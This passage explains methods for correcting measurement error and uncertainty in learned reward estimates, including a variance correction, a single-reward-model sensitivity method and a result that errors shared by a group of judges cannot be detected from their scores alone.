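A designer can correct the estimates for measurement error without changing the penalty curve. If the noise is the same for every option, adding βs²/2 to each reading, where s² is the noise variance, makes the average penalty correct. This requires a good estimate of the variance. If the true variance is 4 and the designer's estimate is 71% too high, the correction at β = 1 is about 3.4 instead of 2, and the objective gets only about a quarter of its proper weight.

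*RewardUQ* (2026) compares common ways of estimating uncertainty in learned rewards and finds that the reward model's size and initialisation matter most. Ono and colleagues' method needs only one reward model. They calculate the smallest change to the model's final layer that would move a response from above average to below average, or the reverse, and give less weight to responses for which a small change is enough. This method scored 60.0% in the summarisation setting where the group of three scored 6.1%.

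None of these corrections can reveal an error that all the measures share. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores from a group of judges can't separate such an error from a real difference in quality, because both raise every score by the same amount. Comparing the group with one better judge isn't enough, since that judge's random errors look like an error shared by the whole group. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside checks with unrelated errors, such as an exact test and a separate judge. For the robot's battery, these could be a voltmeter and a record of how long the robot runs before it stops.
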